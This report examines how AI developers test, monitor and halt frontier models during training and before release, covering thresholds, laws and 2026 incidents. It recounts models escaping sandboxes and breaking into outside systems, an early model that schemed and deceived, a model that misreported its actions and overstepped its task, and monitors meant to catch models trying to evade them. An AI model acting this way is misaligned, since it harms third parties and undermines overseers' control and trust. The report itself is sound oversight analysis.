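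A calendar interval also covers more progress when development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that speed, six months brings about as much progress as a year did before. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, so outsiders can sometimes see results before the public does.

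### A threshold based on the speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is based on whether models can replace researchers or how fast AI is progressing, so it differs from a test on a checkpoint. A company meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress runs at double both its expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without major help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend points to further acceleration.

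Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

To measure this, a developer has to judge how fast its models are improving and why, which it can't do by testing one checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

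On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. Unlike a mid-run test, a threshold that a company can meet through its expectations can give warning before the dangerous model exists, but a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

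The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. It does not require training to stop automatically.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies mainly to planned deployments that might cross a capability threshold, rather than to fixed multiples of compute. But some of its conditions apply during training. It requires safeguards for "Critical" models and suitable security controls for any model that reaches "High" while still in development. These requirements can delay training. After deciding that its Astra models might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving them and kept many of those workloads paused until they met the new standard.

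OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a consequence for crossing a threshold but no fixed schedule for testing whether a model has crossed it. A rule that applies to a model "under development" can only work if somebody tests the model during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, considers the structure better than the 2023 draft's, but argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

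Google DeepMind's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protections. The levels cover misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Under the 2024 version, if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as more precise tests. The option of taking other steps gave the company considerable room to continue training.

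In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine had provisions on how often to test and eight had conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy had both. Under one of the clearest halting rules, Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. METR counted Anthropic's old policy, before the company replaced a general pledge with conditional delays.

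| Developer | Original interval | Later policy | Can the policy require a halt in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise, or three months | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | Yes, in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Twofold rise, or a major breakthrough | Tests tied mainly to planned deployments | Yes, if safeguards required during development are missing |
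| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Evaluations against Critical Capability Levels | METR counts it among the eight policies with such conditions |

### What the law requires before release

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses testing during development most directly. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the worked example, a new run would pass that threshold after 1 per cent of its training.

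Signatories agree to run lighter tests at suitable "trigger points" throughout a model's life, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria. A developer could therefore adopt a fourfold rule or choose a much longer interval. Signatories also commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This comes close to a gate on training, although the company chooses the trigger points and makes the first judgement of risk itself.

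The Code does limit how vague a threshold can be. A passage quoted by METR requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds and how they assess them. They must also explain how they review risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law requires a report when a developer releases a new model, but it sets no schedule for testing during training and doesn't require developers to stop training at any particular level of capability.

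SB 53 can still make a company's own rules binding, because large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to test a model after every fourfold rise in compute, skipping a test could break the law. The requirement makes these promises more reliable, but gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that regulators will use.

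As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. Both centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York's act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. The original bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that would have restricted release but not training.

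The legal thresholds in Europe and California count actual operations, not effective compute. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with half as many operations, these laws will apply later in the run, or not at all.

Companies have written separate documents to meet these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own safety practices. The new framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases models in internal use that might evade oversight. OpenAI says that risk assessment "may" take place during development, while covered models undergo evaluations before deployment. If the remaining risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model without further protections, but it makes no equally clear promise to stop training.

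Anthropic also has a compliance framework, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, regulators may be unable to enforce some of the protections in the voluntary policy.

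### Tests that developers have reported

System cards show that developers test models before they are finished, mostly during post-training. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic reported dangerous-capability evaluations on six versions of the model: an early version with minimal fine-tuning, two versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, two release candidates, and the final model. The tests covered weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomous work, and different versions did best in different areas. Testing only the final version could therefore have missed the highest score in one of these areas.

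Even the earliest of these versions had some fine-tuning. The results are evidence of repeated testing during post-training, but they don't show that Anthropic tested the model at set points in pretraining or that any score could have stopped the run.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test that had a clearer effect. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, either publicly or within Anthropic. Anthropic had also found the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and traced much of this to a fine-tuning dataset it had left out by mistake. Anthropic changed the training, and later versions behaved better. The test led Anthropic to correct the model during development, although no rule had set in advance when to test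 or what result would stop the training run.

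## Have developers stopped training when safeguards fell short?

OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (RL) twice in 2026 and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Anthropic also paused some of its RL. Most of these halts were reactions to security incidents, but one also followed from a capability threshold that OpenAI had published years earlier. OpenAI reported stopping RL, evaluations and tool use, but did not mention stopping pretraining.

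### The Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks inside a sandbox. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay in the sandbox.

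OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended, and did not give exact dates.

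On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests of Astra, an upcoming model, the company could no longer rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability. Broadly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the July breach.

OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the work that did. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests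 this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longest. OpenAI kept training and testing at a smaller scale, to see how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. (That post describes the large run as "restarted", while the August post calls it "planned", so it is unclear how much of it had taken place before the hold.)

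The halts were narrower than some public statements suggested. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", but in its own account, the company named only particular kinds of work, some of which resumed quickly.

Anthropic's position also changed in August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 19 August 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In a 31 August post, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks, so Anthropic could pause the higher-risk ones and keep training in the rest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require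 these steps, because Anthropic did not disclose until November that it had met the threshold that the policy's conditional delays depend on.

### The September halt

In September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

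Accounts of the date differ. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* says the company spotted the problem on 20 September. An alert came within 15 minutes, so the two dates are unlikely both to be right. The later one fits better with a pause that OpenAI announced in late September.

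OpenAI then paused some tool-using training, evaluation and inference (running a model to produce output) for its most capable models for about 11 days. RL and internal use resumed on 1 October, with extra safeguards and no live internet access during frontier training. The models now practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

The ban on internet access replaced a looser restriction. After July, OpenAI had reduced the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept a few for services such as logging and authentication. When it later had AI agents attack those services, they found weaknesses in almost every one. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. They published their findings three weeks after training resumed.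 By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Which of these halts were gates?

In each of OpenAI's halts, somebody had the authority to stop the work and used it, which is one of the four marks of a gate given in the first section. The halts differ on the other three.

| OpenAI's halt | Threshold stated beforehand | Measurement before crossing | Consequence |
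| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-week RL pause | No specific one | No, the breach came first | RL stopped while OpenAI strengthened security and monitoring |
| Astra work, from 7 August | Yes, the "Critical" cyber level | In part: tests came during development, but Astra had probably crossed already | Work below the new security standard stopped |
| Largest RL run, until 28 August | In part: OpenAI raised its requirements during the hold | Yes, smaller-scale training and tests | The run waited |
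| Tool use, from 20 September | For single alerts, but not for the wider pause | No, the breach came first | About 11 days without the affected work |

The Astra halt comes closest to a planned stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the company acted when it could not rule out that level, more than three weeks before it was sure. However, the framework is meant to ensure that protections are ready for a Critical model, and OpenAI was still building many of them when it found that it might have one.

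EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw the two-week pause as in line with the company's earlier commitment to intervene when capabilities begin to outpace its ability to ensure safety. That commitment specifies no test or score as a threshold, so nobody could have used it to predict when the company would stop or to check afterwards whether it had stopped in time.

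The hold on the largest run is harder to classify. As supervised escalation requires, OpenAI trained at a smaller scale and looked at the results before going on to the larger run. But it was raising its requirements while the run was on hold, and it published no score that would have prevented the run from going ahead.

OpenAI published some of the evidence it was gathering at the time. It built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned hacking task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of tests with its production safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

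That is encouraging about Astra, but the paused training run was for future versions. By the end of September OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on staying within what users had authorised. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the September pause did not cover this model. Good results from one model evidently don't carry over to the next, so a developer who relies on them to decide whether to continue training has to measure again during each run.

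### What monitoring costs and how fast it works

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run and every use of a model with tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all RL and evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

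The system works in stages to limit the cost. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token. When a detector flags something worrying, more powerful AI reviewers examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the reviewers detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff.

Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. In a hypothetical RL run that spends 70 units of compute on generating attempts and 30 on updating the model's parameters, monitoring every attempt would add 14 units, or 14 per cent. If only half of that generation involved tools and needed monitoring, the increase would be 7 per cent. A careful developer could probably manage this, though it would have to give up some training or buy more chips.

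OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Meeting both targets should therefore stop a dangerous run within about an hour of detection.

In September, OpenAI detected the problem well within its target but took far longer than an hour to stop the run. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system meant to shorten that delay. Each research job must get permission from Control Room before a model can generate output for it. Once a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job, Control Room denies further permission and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all output stops. This makes stopping quick and reliable once someone or something has decided to stop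 a job, but in September staff were also unsure what to decide.

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the July breach. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models had left the sandbox, which would have given OpenAI more than 30 hours to intervene before they broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a new kind of incident.

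The company also believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the July breach. If so, its main mistake was leaving them out of its own tests.

### A rule that slipped

Part of this monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish that reasoning during RL. If a grader scores it, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high score but is a less reliable guide to what the model will do.

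OpenAI had a policy against rewarding models based on their written reasoning, but on 7 May 2026 it disclosed that some of its training runs had partly done so. Requiring someone to check each grader's inputs before a run and confirm that the reasoning was hidden could have helped prevent this.

OpenAI's September guidelines for training repeat the rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Whether a grader can see the reasoning depends on how engineers set up the run, so an auditor can check it more easily than most claims about alignment.

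### Safety cases for training

Those guidelines appeared on 28 September, during the 11-day halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in these industries. One difficulty is that an RL run changes the model that the safety case describes, whereas an aircraft design stays fixed once a regulator has approved it.

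The fullest account of the guidelines comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. The technical argument has three parts:

- **Alignment training.** The team shows how it avoids teaching bad behaviour. AI agents and people review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour as a result.
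- **Containment.** The team shows that the sandbox, and the research systems around it, can hold the model. It keeps records of the model's activity in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The team shows that its live monitoring catches known kinds of misaligned action, and sets time limits for responding to priority alerts.

For containment, OpenAI also recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox and find its gaps, after a separate safety analysis. A team that did this repeatedly would be testing its containment against the model's growing ability. Of everything in the guidelines, this comes closest to raising capability in supervised steps.

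Approval then works as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
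4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem undermines the safety case, such as a fresh security flaw, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

Because each leader has a veto, two who want to continue can't overrule a worried head of safety, as they could in a majority vote. But all three still work for the company that wants the model, and the research lead is likely to be judged partly on producing it. OpenAI tries to counter these incentives by making whoever leads a run accountable for its safety case, including safety in performance reviews, and giving internal oversight bodies access to the documents.

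According to 卜, the automatic pause begins when nobody answers an alert. In September a person answered within minutes, so this rule alone would not have stopped the run. The August rule, under which staff must pause unless they can show that a top-priority alert is false, applies better to that incident.

When 卜 wrote, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. Some parts were in force by November:

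| Practice | Status |
| --- | --- |
| No live internet access during frontier training | In force since the restart on 1 October |
| Monitoring of all frontier RL runs and evaluations | In force |
| An approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent | In force by November |
| Stopping a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision | In force by November across research systems |
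| A safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from there to customers | In force by November |
| Written dissent, individual vetoes, automatic pause after an unanswered alert | In the September guidelines, which OpenAI was then introducing |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | An aspiration |

The most important change in the table is the requirement for an approved safety case, which comes from *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). In September OpenAI described safety documentation it thought developers should have to produce. By November a researcher could not properly start such a job without it. But a case can be approved without going through a written dissent and three possible vetoes, and outsiders can't read the cases to see how demanding they are.

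thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make a convincing safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that list known risks one by one, since the list may leave something out. He would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff. He would also treat any attempt by a model to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. That last change seems cheap and useful. If only successful escapes count, a developer with a strong sandbox could train an increasingly hostile model without recording a single incident.

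Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, makes the more basic objection that OpenAI assumes its RL has to go ahead and promises to keep incidents to a minimum. He thinks the company should run RL only when it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is difficult, OpenAI has to solve it. OpenAI moved some way towards his position when it cut off live internet access in October.

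Outsiders may soon be able to check part of this. In November, OpenAI signed up outside assessors whose first work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the arrangement valuable but short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

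### Did any halt reach pretraining?

In its August posts, OpenAI described stopping RL, evaluations and inference. In September it halted work that involved tools, and it reported resuming RL and internal use when the halt ended. The safety-case guidelines apply only to RL. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that any pretraining run stopped, though this doesn't prove that all of them continued.

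A developer worried about accidents during training has good reason to stop RL first, because in an RL run the model may execute code and use tools. During pretraining it has no tools, so it can't break into anything.

Stopping RL does less to limit how capable models become, because a developer can pretrain a stronger base model during the pause and apply RL to it afterwards. Cancelling a release has a similar limit, because the developer can keep the base model. OpenAI lost some post-training work on GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use its base model for further RL runs.

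Anthropic said on 30 November that it would postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks, the first publicly announced delay to pretraining. Anthropic says it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay is part of a wider argument about the speed of AI progress, which a later section covers.

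### Security repairs or supervised escalation?

Most of what happened between July and October looks like security repair. Models had escaped a sandbox twice, and OpenAI spent both halts mainly on isolation, network controls and monitoring. Work resumed as each environment met the new standard, and no limit was stated on how capable the models could become. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some work, "but neither is stopping".

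This description omits that OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of what its tests showed the model could do, under a threshold OpenAI had published before the model existed. Astra itself had not escaped. The description also omits that OpenAI held back its largest RL run until it had trained and tested at a smaller scale. A developer that only wanted to repair its sandbox would have had less reason to ask for more evidence of alignment.

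The two explanations also overlap more than the argument suggests. A sandbox's security depends on how capable the model inside it is, so a developer has to keep making repairs as its models improve, and hold training back whenever the repairs fall behind. Doing this regularly and in advance would be supervised escalation.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped training when its safeguards fell short, but it did so late and under pressure. Twenty-three days after it restarted the large run under new requirements, it had to stop again because a model had reached the internet by another route. The company has since turned some of its emergency measures into standing rules, which is better evidence of supervised escalation than the halts are. It also says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it does not know whether other developers apply comparable standards. A company in that position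 has a strong incentive to accept a weak safety case, and for now OpenAI's own staff decide which cases are good enough.

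## What checks does a finished model pass before wider release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test a finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, then widen access in steps. In 2026, test results led OpenAI to cancel one release and restrict another. But OpenAI's tests missed serious failures that appeared only when its staff used a model for real work.

### OpenAI's three stages

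Under the process OpenAI published in November 2026, a model needs one safety review before internal deployment and another before release to customers. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Access added | Main protections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | None outside the sandbox | Sandboxing and monitoring |
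| Internal deployment | Staff, for practical work | The wider internet, Slack messages, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Customers' own computers, for example through the coding agent Codex | The same, plus protections against misuse |

OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave during training, so it relies mostly on containment at that stage. After the first review, the model can act on real systems, and a sandbox no longer limits the damage from a mistake. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenAI's post, the company then watches for attempts to get round security restrictions, data leaks, and sensitive information sent to unauthorised destinations.

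OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The November post says only that the company's judgements "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so some may be made without that review.

For models covered by its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, as with Astra in August.

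The review before internal deployment matters because a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares such an accident to a test plane that "fell on people who weren't even passengers". The article also describes less visible dangers, such as an employee misusing a version without safeguards or a model quietly corrupting the research that shapes its successors.

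In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommended that companies test models for scheming, and put controls in place, before using them internally. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a review process for this step. Anthropic also argues there that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

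Anthropic splits the work between several teams. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team tested the model of that name for specific dangerous abilities in early 2026, and another reviewed and criticised the findings. The results then went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision. The second team's role is similar to that of the written dissent in OpenAI's training guidelines, and at both companies the people who can overrule the critics also run the business.

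Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended safety-case reviews from public launches to some internal deployments, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The extension covers large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities, so it is narrower than OpenAI's rule that every model needs a review before staff use it for practical work.

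Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon, its latest leading model, against the company's Critical Capability Levels and commissioned independent tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers how testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities and whether it might deliberately underperform.

thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google couldn't rule out several thresholds, and that the model's red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". That wording implies that Google sets pass marks before launch, which is one mark of a gate. But he found many of the scores impossible to interpret, and says Google sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

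### What each kind of check can show

| Check | Example | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Turning a known software flaw into a working attack | The model probably lacks the ability | Ability that testers failed to draw out |
| Behaviour test | Giving the model a planted opportunity to cheat | The model behaves well in similar situations | Situations nobody thought of, or a model that behaves well only in tests |
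| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Experts trying to get a forbidden answer | The safeguards withstood these attackers | Attackers with more time or different ideas |
| Outside testing | A government institute running its own tests | The result doesn't depend on the developer's staff | Anything the testers had no time or access to examine |

Dangerous-capability evaluations work best for ruling an ability out. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. If a model scores well below them after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably hasn't reached the threshold. A high score is less conclusive, because the test only approximates a real attack. OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as red-teaming and more expensive outside tests, and makes an overall judgement.

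This method fails once models pass nearly every test, because a very high score can't show that a model is below a capability threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its tests to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the next threshold for autonomous research, so it relied partly on a survey of its employees. In July, thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that judgement was taking their place. Employees who use a model every day may judge it well, but they have a stake in its release, and outsiders can't repeat the survey.

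Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of whether Astra respected warnings, exploited a planted opportunity during difficult hacking tasks, and was honest with users when its search tool was broken. OpenAI also forecast how the model would misbehave in practice by simulating the work its staff give to Codex. A chapter on monitorability covers further tests, including whether the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought and whether it can evade a monitor.

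Red-teaming covers the safeguards as well as the model. Before releasing GPT-5.6 more widely in the summer of 2026, OpenAI used automated attacks to search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's refusals across many prompts. It also hired outside experts to try attacks that an automated system might miss, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026).

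Testing a model one prompt at a time can miss problems. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November paper that refusal rates on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can start with a harmless question and gradually change the context. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on tracking people and on influence operations, differences that a single average would have hidden.

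Outside testers sometimes get different results from the developer. In OpenAI's own tests, described in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra departed from safety rules more often than Sol, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. Both results can be correct because the tests created different opportunities to misbehave, but OpenAI's results alone would have made Astra look like the safer model.

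### Thresholds and safeguards in recent system cards

OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test GPT-6 Astra before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported that OpenAI later released the model despite its "Critical" hacking ability, but limited its full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

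A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The table compares them with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Could help make known weapons (CB-1), but below the threshold for novel ones (CB-2) | "High" |
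| Hacking | Equal to or better than Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported test; no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | "Critical" |
| AI research | Below Anthropic's threshold | "High", a first for a model OpenAI has released |
| Outside evidence | Tests consistent with the finding on AI research | Mixed results on biology and hacking |
| Safeguards | Expanded biological safeguards and a wider margin against jailbreaks | More monitoring; fewer cyber refusals only for a separately approved group |

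Anthropic reached its CB-2 judgement on Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly on the biology tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Reusing an earlier assessment saves time, but it also carries over any mistakes. Anthropic held the earlier judgement "with some uncertainty", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

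Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its scientists and engineers in AI research, and said that, by its internal measures, AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, something that tests on a single released model would not have shown.

In tests without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. The released product therefore depends heavily on classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is encouraging but covers only the attacks people had tried.

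The outside results on GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to combine. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both improvements and declines. AISI placed the model at the frontier for hacking, but Irregular, a security company, found no improvement. The disagreement suggests that measured progress can depend as much on the choice of test as on the change in the model.

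OpenAI also described how a model that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement could do harm inside the company. The model might change test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Such work could look ordinary and still weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stronger containment. thezvi calls these steps "not nothing" but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most.

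### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release because the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model inaccurately described what it had done in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

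Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points. The company gave up a flagship launch only weeks away. This is good evidence that behaviour tests can stop a release at OpenAI, even without a security incident involving that model.

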